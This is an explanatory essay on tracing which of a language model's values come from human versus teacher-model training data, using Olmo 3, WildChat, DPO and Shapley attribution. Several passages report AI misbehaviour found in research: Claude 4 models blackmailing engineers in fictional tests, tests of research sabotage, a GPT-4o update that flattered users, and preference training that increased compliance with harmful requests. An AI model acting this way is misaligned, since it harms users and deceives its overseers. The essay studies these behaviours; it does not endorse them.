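# Tracing which values in a trained model came from humans and which from teacher models

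## Where human and machine data enter a model's training

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it first on an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and then on much smaller collections of examples and judgements that turn the predictor into an assistant. People used to supply most of those examples and judgements, but other language models now generate a large share of them, and often decide which of two answers is better. Tracing a model's values means working out which of these sources a particular opinion or habit in the finished model came from.

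A chatbot asked "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" may list some considerations and decline to take a side. Its maker would like to know which training data led to this behaviour. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same behaviour in a version of Meta's Llama 3 with three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights), after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between members of the public and a chatbot. The average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training steps. Training the same starting model on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers generated by a language model, barely changed neutrality (up 0.01) but raised support for immigration by 0.15.

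The public wrote only the questions in WildChat. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model with a reputation for noncommittal answers, wrote the replies, and Bhatia and colleagues think the first model's neutrality probably came from those replies. This is a good guess, but to confirm it, someone would have to keep the questions, replace the answers and train the model again.

Tracing values is harder in a commercial chatbot, because its training has several stages and both people and models contribute to most of them. Few developers disclose the whole sequence, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) does for its Olmo 3 models, publishing the data, code and intermediate versions.

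### Pretraining and midtraining

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, lowers the next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token (a word or part of a word), averaged over the text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 5.9 trillion tokens for this stage. Ordinary web pages make up 76 per cent of them, academic PDFs 14 per cent and computer code 7 per cent. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04 per cent.

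Most of this is human writing, but the web crawl runs to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, so some unknown share of the pages must be machine-written. The Olmo team also used an automatic classifier to decide which pages to drop and which to repeat, up to seven times. The classifier's examples of good text included WildChat conversations, so resemblance to a chatbot conversation helped determine which human writing the model saw most often.

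Midtraining continues with the same loss on 100 billion tokens, chosen more carefully. Sources that Ettinger and colleagues tag as synthetic, meaning model-generated, become the majority, at about 58 per cent of the mix. Some are entirely machine-written, such as reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Others are human writing that a model reworked. GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, and Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrote web pages about mathematics, so a single example can come from both a human and a model. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists synthetic text within a corpus of more than ten trillion tokens.

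A *base model* is a model that has been through only pretraining, including midtraining. Researchers often use it as the "before" in before-and-after comparisons. It is a poor stand-in for purely human opinion, because its training data already includes a good deal of text from other models.

### Supervised fine-tuning

A base model given a question may well continue with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training on pairs of a prompt and an example response. The loss is the same as before, but it counts only the response's tokens, as *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes for an earlier Olmo model. For a prompt x and a response y, training lowers −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y after x. The model learns to imitate the whole response, including its tone and any opinion it contains.

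In *distillation*, a *student* model is trained to imitate responses written by a *teacher* model. Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, trained on about 2.3 million distilled examples. For chat and safety, the team took prompts from WildChat and similar collections and had DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, write new answers. Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote the answers for much of the mathematics and code. A model "trained on WildChat" can therefore have GPT-3.5 as its teacher in one laboratory and DeepSeek R1 in another, so the data set's name is not enough to identify who taught the model about a topic such as immigration.

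The Olmo team apparently expected the teacher models' answers to pass on opinions. One of its filters removed examples whose reasoning excessively reflected "Chinese political values". Such a filter catches only the values its designers thought to look for, so it would not remove a habit of even-handedness.

A model can also accumulate teachers over successive stages of training. Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for ordinary chat, starts from the fine-tuned weights of the Think model and trains on roughly 2.2 million further examples. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the team replaced older answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones by GPT-4.1, but *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists all three among the sources. The two descriptions differ on which teachers were used, even though the data set is openly published. Under either description, the model has teachers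 from at least three companies.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of compute to repeat. Many experiments therefore use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains only two thin matrices, whose product is added to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 16 cuts the trainable numbers from 16.8 million to about 131,000. An effect that appears under LoRA may be weaker or stronger in full fine-tuning, so it matters which method an experiment used.

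### Preference optimisation

Preference optimisation trains a model towards some responses and away from others. Each example consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. In the classic version human raters make the choice, and developers train a *reward model* on their choices: a second model that gives any response a numerical score, which reinforcement learning then pushes upwards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It lowers

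−log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)] )

Here y₊ is the preferred response, y₋ is the rejected one, and π₀ is the model before this stage. The constant β scales the comparison, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred response gains more probability relative to π₀ than the rejected one does. The loss depends only on this contrast, so if both responses avoid the immigration question in the same way, the model learns almost nothing about immigration from the pair.

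The Olmo 3 team built the 200,000 preference pairs for Olmo 3 Think without human comparisons. They generated the preferred responses with Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones with the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, assuming that the larger model usually answers better. For Olmo 3 Instruct, they added pairs chosen by GPT-4.1 acting as an *AI judge*, a model that scores or compares responses in place of a human rater.

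The same text can affect a model differently at different training stages. When the team took a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model and trained it further to imitate Qwen3 32B's responses, its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they used those responses as the preferred half of each pair, the score rose to 72.9. These benchmarks test reasoning, coding and knowledge, so they provide little direct evidence about values. The results still give reason not to judge a text's influence without knowing how the model trained on it.

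### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on responses it writes itself, with no target text from humans or other models. A complete response, including any reasoning, is called a *rollout*. The Olmo 3 procedure generates several rollouts for a prompt, scores each one and subtracts the group's average score. It then makes the tokens of above-average rollouts more likely and those of below-average rollouts less likely.

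A program scores mathematics answers by comparing them with a reference, and scores code by running tests. For general chat, which makes up about a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts used for Olmo 3 Think, Qwen3 32B scores each response between 0 and 1, sometimes without a reference answer.

A judge influences a student model differently from a teacher. A teacher's demonstrations carry its wording and opinions, and an investigator can search them later. A judge only gives numerical scores to text that the student wrote. Those scores can strengthen or weaken what the student already tends to write.

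People can still supply the scores. Nathan Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, describes the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI had tuned on users' thumbs-up ratings. The model began to flatter users and encourage bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. This behavior came from human approval, so human data is not necessarily the safe option.

The order of the stages varies too. *Represented but misread* (2026) gives the sequence for Apertus 1.5 8B, another open model, as SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. One line of Olmo 3 models was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

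### Principles that people write and a model applies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a written statement of values in training. In its original method, constitutional AI, a model criticised and revised its own answers according to a list of principles. A model then picked the less harmful of several answers, and reinforcement learning used those picks in place of human ratings. Anthropic reported that the resulting model "received no human data on harmlessness", though people supplied the principles and a few worked examples.

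In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long prose constitution that explains its reasons. The company has Claude use it to write documents, conversations and responses, and to rank possible responses, as training material for future Claude models. Outside experts and earlier versions of Claude commented on the text while Anthropic was writing it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude produced one small data set, in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas. Claude drafts a user's request and improves it, then writes a reply under an added instruction that encourages it to follow the constitution. Finally, it rereads the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the reply to fit. The last step matters most. In tests that tempt a model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for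 a crime, a student model trained on the full data set misbehaved about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for one trained without the final rewriting. Anthropic's staff set the standard for the replies, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the sentences that the student imitated.

### Values, dispositions and stances

A *disposition* is a measurable tendency of a model to respond in a certain way across many prompts. Examples include flattery and a tendency to doubt that the year is really 2026. A *value* is a disposition shown on questions that call for a judgement of what is good or right. Whether to stop immigration is such a question, while the current immigration rate is a matter of fact.

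Researchers can't read a model's values directly from its weights, so they work with *stances*, the positions the model takes in particular answers. Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic as the average probabilities, across many questions and sampled answers, that an answer supports the topic, stays neutral or opposes it. A model with 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 on immigration would mostly stay neutral. Researchers can use this definition without deciding whether a model believes anything, and they can compare the numbers before and after a stage of training.

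A weakness of using questions to measure a model's values is that the stances it expresses depend on how the questions are worded. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". A single answer is weak evidence of a value, and even a large set of questions measures only the situations it covers.

### Why the source matters

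To change a model's disposition, a developer has to know which data to change. Claude 4 models had blackmailed engineers in fictional tests, and Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: safety training that accidentally encouraged such conduct, a side effect of other training, or a gap in the safety data. They mainly blamed the gap, arguing that when later training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on its *pretraining prior*, the behaviour it learned from its pretraining data, which in this case probably included science fiction about dangerous machines. In one experiment, training on new documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In another, the more obvious remedy of training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations cut the misconduct rate only from 22 to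 15 per cent.

Deleting suspicious training examples may not remove a habit from the student model. Researchers at Google DeepMind found small groups of prompts where changing the teacher removed a habit, but dropping the prompts left it almost unchanged. In other cases, the problem does come from identifiable examples. Ai2 (2026) reports that preference training made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests, and that the research company Goodfire traced part of this change to pairs in which the preferred response encouraged compliance.

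A company's responsibility for its model's values also depends on where they came from. When a company writes a principle and gets the behaviour it describes, it can defend or amend the principle. But it never decided on the opinions its model inherited from a competitor's model, although it did choose that teacher. Lambert distinguishes a constitution in the original sense, which is used in training, from a document like OpenAI's Model Spec, which states the developer's intended behaviour for the model and so lets outsiders identify departures from it. Anthropic wants its new constitution to serve both purposes.

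A model may be called "aligned with human preferences" even when an AI judge supplied the preferences. The standard definition of preference data still assumes human raters. Bhatia and colleagues use that definition but train on UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from an AI judge. For Olmo 3 Think, the claim would be false if it meant that people had compared the answers. AI judges learned from human writing, and often from human ratings, so they may pass on people's preferences indirectly. How faithfully a judge reproduces people's choices is an empirical question that can't be settled by the data set's label.

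## What it means for a value to come from a source

Saying that a chatbot got its neutrality on immigration from GPT-3.5 means that a second model, trained the same way but without GPT-3.5's replies or with other replies in their place, would take sides more often. The second model may never have been trained. The claim is a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened under different conditions. More generally, a disposition comes from a source to the extent that the measured disposition would have been different if the source had been absent from training or replaced by a stated alternative.

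A student model may repeat a teacher's stock phrases but have learned them from web pages, so resemblance is weaker evidence of a source than it appears. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) applies the counterfactual definition to image generators, where the sources are groups of training pictures, such as artistic styles. The method approximates a model trained without each group. It identified the most influential group more reliably than a search for training pictures that resembled the output.

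### Absent or replaced

Suppose, in an invented example, that a model trained on a teacher model's demonstrations declines to take sides in 65 of 100 answers to contested political questions. The figure would be 30 without the demonstrations, 40 if people had written the answers instead, and 62 if a second teacher model had answered the same prompts. The demonstrations therefore account for 35 points compared with no demonstrations, 25 compared with human answers, and 3 compared with the other teacher's answers. The neutrality came from using a chatbot as the teacher, and the choice of chatbot made little difference.

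All three figures are correct, but each can be interpreted only against its baseline. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the data mixture are different counterfactuals, so an estimate for one does not justify a conclusion about another. For example, Google DeepMind's researchers could remove some habits by changing the teacher but not by dropping the prompts.

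"Absent" also needs a definition. A developer who drops a third of the examples can either shorten the training run or repeat the remaining examples, which replaces the source with more of everything else. The starting point also matters. For large image models, Murata and colleagues retrain from a fixed pretrained model because training from scratch is too expensive. Doing the same with a language model would remove a teacher from fine-tuning but keep whatever the base model had already learned from machine-written web pages.

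### A worked example

Suppose a developer has three sources of training data: conversations written entirely by people (human logs, H), demonstrations by a teacher model (S), and preferences from an AI judge (J). The developer trains a separate model on each combination of sources and measures how often, per 100 answers, it declines to take sides. The scores are again invented.

| Sources used | None | H | S | J | H+S | H+J | S+J | H+S+J |
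|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 20 | 40 | 15 | 45 | 30 | 60 | 65 |

Training on all the sources raises the score by 55 points, from 10 to 65. The simplest way to divide this gain among them is *leave-one-out*, which means training on all but one source and recording how far the score drops.

- Without H, the score falls from 65 to 60, so H contributes 5.
- Without S, it falls from 65 to 30, so S contributes 35.
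- Without J, it falls from 65 to 45, so J contributes 20.

These contributions add up to 60, more than the gain they are supposed to explain. The surplus comes from *interaction*, meaning that one source's effect depends on which others are present. The demonstrations alone add 30 points and the judge alone adds 5, but together they add 50, which is 15 more than the sum of their separate effects. A plausible explanation is that the judge favours balanced answers but can reward only what the student writes, and the student learns to write balanced answers from the demonstrations. Leave-one-out counts those 15 points in both S's contribution and J's. Smaller interactions, some of them negative, reduce the overall surplus to 5.

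The standard way to share out a joint gain without double counting comes from the theory of cooperative games. According to Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, Lloyd Shapley introduced the method in 1953. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a player's value as "his expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For training data, the players are sources and a coalition is the set of sources that a developer trains on. Write v(T) for the score after training on a set T, and n for the number of sources. The Shapley value of source i is

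φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

where the sum runs over every set T that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |T| is the number of sources in T. The second bracket is the amount that i adds to T. The first is a weight, and *Compositional RL* (2026) explains where it comes from. Add the sources one at a time, in every possible order. The weight is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of T come before i. So the Shapley value is the average amount a source adds when it joins, over all orders of joining.

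Three sources have six orders:

| Order of joining | H adds | S adds | J adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, S, J | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| H, J, S | 10 | 35 | 10 |
| S, H, J | 5 | 30 | 20 |
| S, J, H | 5 | 30 | 20 |
| J, H, S | 15 | 35 | 5 |
| J, S, H | 5 | 45 | 5 |
| Average | 8.3 | 33.3 | 13.3 |

Every row adds up to 55, so the averages do too. The 15 extra points that S and J produce together now count once, with half going to each.

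Shapley's formula is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the whole gain, interchangeable sources get equal shares, and a source that never changes the score gets nothing. The fourth condition, additivity, is that when a score is the sum of several scores, a source's share of it is the sum of its shares of each. Additivity is useful for measuring values because a source's share of average neutrality across twenty topics equals the average of its shares on the separate topics.

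Data valuation researchers adopted the Shapley value in 2019, largely to work out what to pay people for their data. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) considers how to share profits among contributors. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) allow a "source" to be one example or a whole collection. They valued the records of 22 British health centres for predicting disease, and the Nottingham centre's records had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Likewise, a source of training data can weaken a disposition in a model, in which case its share is negative. Ghorbani and Zou also insist that a share is meaningful only relative to the training method, the measure and the rest of the data.

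A developer deciding whether to drop the judge needs the leave-one-out figure, 20, because that is how far the score would fall. The Shapley figure of 13.3 is better suited to dividing responsibility fairly for a model that already exists, and it doesn't predict the effect of any single change to the data.

Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the number of combinations doubles with each new source. In *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) divided the UltraFeedback preference data into nine sources, which would ordinarily take 511 training runs, but they needed only nine, one per source. Each run shifts the log-probability of a response, and they prove that for DPO and related methods the shifts from separate sources add up, apart from a constant that depends only on the prompt. The proof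 assumes that training reaches its exact optimum. In practice, on four families of small models, the preferences reconstructed by adding the shifts differed from those of models trained on the combined sources by at most twice the ordinary variation between repeated runs. The study measured answer quality with three reward models, so a source with a share near zero could still have a large effect on neutrality.

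### Redundant and complementary sources

Leave-one-out does worst when either of two sources can replace the other. Suppose a model scores 10 without either of two teachers and 50 with one or both. Removing either teacher alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives each of them zero, even though removing both loses 40 points. In the Shapley calculation, whichever teacher joins first adds 40 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 20 when averaged over the two orders.

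This is likely in practice. Olmo 3 Instruct has several teachers, and if two of them avoid political questions in the same way, an investigator who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither is the source of that behavior.

Adding up the effects of single sources can also overstate their combined effect. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, note that two near-duplicate examples can each look influential although adding both does about as much as adding one. Each of the two teachers adds 40 points to a model that has neither, so their effects sum to 80, double the true gain from using both. Influence scores, which estimate the effect of single examples without retraining, usually rely on such sums.

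In the opposite case, the score stays at 10 unless both sources are present, when it jumps to 50. One source might be demonstrations of a rare style and the other a judge that rewards it. Leave-one-out gives each source 40, while Shapley gives each 20, the same as for the redundant teachers. The Shapley values therefore don't distinguish the two cases, even though a developer who wants to remove the habit must drop both redundant teachers but only one of the sources here.

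*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example with four groups of data. Training succeeds only if it includes group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. Each group has a Shapley value of one quarter, so any two groups appear to be worth one half, but four of the six pairs succeed completely and the other two fail completely. Reports of Shapley values should therefore include the table of scores, or at least the results of removing sources in pairs.

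How much interactions between sources matter depends on the data. Heidari and colleagues built a reasoning task with 24 groups, some redundant and some complementary, and trained models on different subsets. A predictor that allowed for interactions had 89 per cent less error on unseen subsets than one that gave each group a fixed contribution. When they fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model on facts about sport and music, allowing for interactions raised the share of variation explained only from 58 to 67 per cent. Neither experiment measured values, but the second suggests that a fixed contribution per source is a usable first approximation in ordinary fine-tuning, though it leaves much of the variation unexplained.

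### The empty baseline and the order of training

The Shapley calculation needs an empty score, which is the score of a model trained on none of the sources. Tamine and colleagues use the base model, which is the natural choice but awkward for values. If the investigator counts a base model's rambling as declining to take sides, the empty score in the worked example might be 25 instead of 10. The gain to be explained would then shrink to 40, and the Shapley values would be 3.3 for the logs, 28.3 for the demonstrations and 8.3 for the judge. The leave-one-out figures would stay the same because they don't use the empty score.

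Models trained on very little data cause a similar problem. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, examine methods that average the effect of adding a source to different sets of other sources, and differ only in how they weight those sets. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest set, Shapley gives each set size equal total weight, and the Banzhaf value weights every set equally. Diehl and Wilson show that defensible choices about the smallest sets can substantially change how much credit sources get, and that someone can exploit this freedom to favour a chosen contributor.

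The worked example is open to the same objection. Nobody would release a model trained only on an AI judge's preferences, so an investigator might reasonably decide that one source is too little and assign all three single-source models the base score of 10. The demonstrations' share then falls from 33.3 to 25.8 and the judge's rises from 13.3 to 18.3, even though the finished model is the same. An investigator should choose such rules before seeing the scores and report how much the shares change under other rules.

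Training order is different from the orders of joining in the Shapley table, which are used only for averaging. A real model trains on its data in one order, and every score in the table assumes that order. Suppose the developer moves the human logs to the end of training, where they overwrite part of what the teacher taught, and the full model's score drops from 65 to 55. If the other scores in the comparison stay the same, the demonstrations' leave-one-out contribution falls from 35 to 25 and the logs' falls from +5 to −5, even though the training examples haven't changed.

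In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) define leave-one-out influence at a particular moment in training as the effect of removing an example from the step at which the model saw it, while leaving the rest of the run unchanged. Under this definition, two identical examples can have different effects if the model sees them at different steps. An early example about quantum computing loses influence if many similar ones follow, because the later ones teach the same thing. In a language model with 410 million parameters, they estimated that data had the most influence during a very short phase at the start of training and again towards the end.

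Heidari and colleagues found that the relation between two sources can also change during training. They divided arithmetic problems into eight groups and trained models on all 256 combinations of those groups. Two halves of the hardest material reinforced each other around the time the models learned to solve such problems, but were redundant by the end of training. An investigator who had stopped the runs earlier would have reported that the halves were complementary.

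Tamine and colleagues provide some evidence that the order of preference sources matters little. In their tests, changing the order made at most twice as much difference as retraining with a new random seed. But all nine sources came from one data set and went through the same kind of training, so we can infer little from these tests about the effect of moving human conversations from before preference optimisation to after it.

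### Immediate and ultimate sources

A student model may learn a value, such as neutrality, from a teacher model that learned it from people. The value's *immediate source* is the person or model that wrote or judged the examples the student trained on. An *ultimate source* is a rater, author or policy writer from whom the teacher got the value.

A value's immediate and ultimate sources require different counterfactual tests. To test the immediate source, a developer changes the teacher's demonstrations and retrains the student. To test an ultimate source, a developer changes the teacher's training, for instance by replacing its human raters, and then retrains the student on new demonstrations from the new teacher. The first test shows which data to change. The second helps identify whose judgements the student reflects, but few people could run it because it requires control over the teacher's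 training.

One view is that "human or teacher" is a false choice, because teachers are trained on human writing and human ratings, so whatever they pass on comes indirectly from humans. This is partly right, since the people and the teacher are links in one chain and the habit needs both. If we treat them as separate players in a Shapley calculation, we get the complementary case above, with credit split evenly. But any habit passed down such a chain would get the same split, so we learn nothing about this particular habit from it.

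A teacher model does more than pass on human values. It selects among them. Its training text contains fierce arguments for and against immigration, but its demonstrations may contain only the cautious summary. It can also amplify a preference. Suppose human raters prefer the neutral answer in 55 comparisons out of 100. A teacher trained purely to win such comparisons does best by being neutral every time, which turns a slight majority into a fixed habit. Developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, which softens this effect. A teacher can also distort what raters wanted. For example, if they reward caution about weapons, the teacher may become cautious about tax policy too, a habit the raters caused even though none of them valued caution on that topic.

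The reply to the claim that "it all comes from people" seems to me the stronger position for anyone who wants to use the answer. The claim is true of nearly every disposition a model has, so it cannot explain why two students with different teachers disagree. It also encourages readers to assume that people would endorse the result because they are somewhere in the chain. We can check whether they would by comparing the teacher's stances with those of the people who trained it.

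Raters follow guidelines that somebody wrote, so a value can be traced back past the raters. How far back to trace it depends on what one could change. For the ethical-advice data that Claude wrote under Anthropic's constitution, Anthropic could keep the constitution and have a different model write the replies, or keep Claude and amend the constitution. If only amending the constitution changed the student model's stance, the constitution, which people wrote, would be the source worth debating.

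## Labelling each training example by who wrote it and who judged it

A developer can remove a teacher's demonstrations or replace a judge's preferences only after working out which examples they are. The first practical step is therefore an internal table with one row per training example. Each row holds a *source label*, a record of who wrote the prompt, who wrote the response and who judged it. Seven columns cover most cases:

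- Prompt author: the person, group or model that wrote the question.
- Response author: the same for the answer, with two entries for a preference pair.
- Hidden instructions: any text that the response author saw and the student model doesn't.
- Later editor or filter: anyone or anything that rewrote the text or decided whether to keep it.
- Judge: whoever scored the response or chose between two.
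- Rubric author: whoever wrote the criteria that the judge applied.
- Teacher's version and date: the exact model, and when it produced the text.

Goodfire could trace part of Olmo's increased compliance to particular preference pairs because Ai2 publishes both responses in every pair.

A label can easily omit the hidden instructions a model was given. For one experiment, Bhatia and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an Alibaba model, answer 9,453 prompts twice. System prompts told it to support a given position, such as support for abortion, in one answer and to oppose it in the other. Someone who knew only which model wrote the answers would attribute to it opinions that the researchers had dictated.

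The version matters because a company can change a model without changing its name. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine-generated preference data at equal cost. The study used only models with public weights, partly so that no company could update one during the study.

### Why a dataset's name misleads

To count the loss only on the response, programs for supervised fine-tuning usually give every token a mask m, which is 0 for the user's words and 1 for the assistant's, and lower

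−Σ mₜ log π(tokenₜ | earlier tokens) / Σ mₜ

The *trained tokens* are those with a mask of 1. If someone types a 40-token question and a chatbot gives a 300-token reply, the example has 300 trained tokens, all written by the chatbot. The model reads the question tokens, which determine what the reply is about, but it doesn't learn to produce them. A log of people's conversations with a chatbot may therefore have no trained tokens written by humans.

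Masking can be set differently at each stage, so an investigator has to check every stage. For example, Olmo 3's midtraining mix includes instruction data as plain text. If the loss there covers every token, as in ordinary pretraining, the model is trained on the questions as well as the answers.

WildChat is the standard example of a dataset with a misleading name. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered the public free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect the transcripts, and gathered a million conversations with more than 2.5 million turns. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), the replies came mainly from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, between April 2023 and May 2024.

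To see what a model might learn about contested topics from these replies, Bhatia and colleagues retrieved the WildChat items most similar to their 550 test questions and had GPT-4o classify the stance of each. It rated 72.3 per cent of them neutral. In a random sample of 500 neutral items, 62 per cent were refusals and 38 per cent gave a balanced account. Refusals therefore make up about 45 per cent of the retrieved items (0.62 × 0.723). These figures apply only to the retrieved items, not to WildChat as a whole.

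Bhatia and colleagues conclude that WildChat's neutrality comes mainly from refusals inherited from GPT-3.5. A version column would allow a simple check of this. If GPT-4 refused similar questions much less often, the evidence that GPT-3.5 was the source would be stronger.

Even WildChat's prompts need checking. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, has huge spikes in daily conversations towards the end of the period it covers. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only conversations from before September 2024, to avoid most of this non-conversational activity. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning uses prompts from the same release. Ettinger and colleagues found so much role-play in WildChat that they limited each fictional character to ten examples. One character had appeared 1,284 times in a draft set of 57,819 prompts. The label "member of the public" may be accurate for such prompts even though they are hardly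 representative of the public.

Other dataset names can also mislead. Volunteers wrote both the prompts and the replies in OpenAssistant, but Olmo 3 Think's training data kept only the prompts and paired them with replies from DeepSeek R1, as it did with WildChat. People wrote only 175 seed examples for Alpaca, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated the rest.

### Machine text in supposedly human data

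A developer who pays crowd workers to write answers may get a chatbot's instead. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of crowd workers used language models to produce text. That estimate came from a summarising task, which is easy to hand to a chatbot.

The rate across ordinary work seems to be far lower. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers with their records on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. ChatGPT had helped with 1 per cent of 712,930 submissions, and the rate didn't detectably increase over more than three years. The figure could be too low, because most of the workers also used other chatbots whose histories the researchers didn't have. It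 could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

A dataset can be badly affected even when the average is 1 per cent. About 68 per cent of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but 21 people accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions. A source label should therefore include an anonymous worker number, so investigators can examine one person's answers together. Payment is not evidence that a person did the work, because researchers approved 99.6 per cent of the assisted submissions, including all 60 for which the instructions were known to forbid AI and a payment decision had been made.

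Preference labels recorded as human can also come from AI. Sehgal and colleagues found that 53 per cent of AI-assisted submissions included a choice, rating or other fixed-format answer, and 55 per cent included a subjective or personal response, such as an attitude or preference. A worker who pastes two responses into ChatGPT and reports its choice is submitting an AI judge's label as a human one, and leaves no text that could be checked for AI use.

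The best time to catch a worker using a chatbot is while they are answering. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, recorded the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants and flagged those who pasted text or typed too few keys for the length of their answer. A worker could avoid being flagged by retyping the chatbot's answer.

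Models also rewrite text that people wrote. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) separates a text's *ideas* (its claims, events and organisation) from its *prose* (the words that express them). This distinction helps in tracing values because a person can supply an opinion on immigration while a model supplies the wording, or the reverse. The source label should record who supplied each, and the developer should keep the original text, since even light editing by a model can change a passage's meaning.

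An editor can affect a student's scores without being its teacher or its judge. For Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, GPT-4.1 rewrote examples from an older instruction set, Tülu 3, and extracted reference answers for the judge to use. The row for each example therefore needs to record who wrote the reference answer.

### Preference pairs with two authors

The preference pairs for Olmo 3 are in a collection called Dolci. In the Think version, every pair consists of one response from Qwen3 32B and one from Qwen3 0.6B, and the judge column should read "none: larger model preferred by rule". About 33,000 of the 200,000 prompts come from UltraFeedback, but the pairs use neither UltraFeedback's responses nor its AI judge.

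The Instruct version has about 260,000 prompts and mixes several methods. Some pairs follow the same rule about model size. For others, a GPT judge rated responses from a pool that always included weak models, and the team used the worst response as the rejected one. In some longer conversations, a model wrote the user's follow-up questions, and the final replies came either from the two Qwen models or from GPT-4o (preferred) and GPT-3.5 (rejected). Two neighbouring rows can therefore differ in who wrote the responses, who judged them and even what kind of author wrote the prompts.

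Filtering can remove the evidence needed to fill in the table. For the Think pairs, Ettinger and colleagues filtered the preferred responses for signs of another model's identity, but not the rejected ones. The clearest clue to who wrote a response is a mention of its maker, so developers should record the author before filtering out such mentions.

### Three rows and three ways of counting

The sample rows below come from WildChat and two sets of preference pairs. One is HH-RLHF, a 2022 Anthropic dataset in which people compared a model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Banerjee and colleagues generated the other with Tülu 3 8B, which played both user and assistant.

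| Example | Prompt author | Response author | Hidden instructions | Editor or filter | Judge | Rubric author | Teacher's version and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat conversation | Member of the public | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Unknown | English only | None | None | Version unknown; date from transcript |
| HH-RLHF pair | Crowd worker | Anthropic model (both) | Unknown | Unknown | Crowd worker | Anthropic | Version unknown; 2022 or earlier |
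| Synthetic pair | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 8B (both) | Random persona for the opening question | Automatic filter; ties removed | Qwen3 32B, majority of 32 votes | Banerjee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT |

Models wrote the responses in HH-RLHF, but the dataset usually counts as human data because people chose between them. Banerjee and colleagues, like many developers, build their fine-tuning data from the preferred response in each pair. A model fine-tuned this way on HH-RLHF imitates only machine-written text.

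How human a dataset is therefore depends on what one counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 1,000 examples:

- 600 chat logs, in which people wrote the prompts and a model wrote 300-token replies.
- 100 demonstrations, in which people wrote both the prompts and 150-token replies.
- 300 preference pairs, in which a model wrote the prompts and both 200-token responses. People judged 225 of the pairs and an AI judge the other 75.

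| What is counted | Human | Total | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with a human prompt | 700 | 1,000 | 70% |
| Trained tokens | 15,000 | 315,000 | 4.8% |
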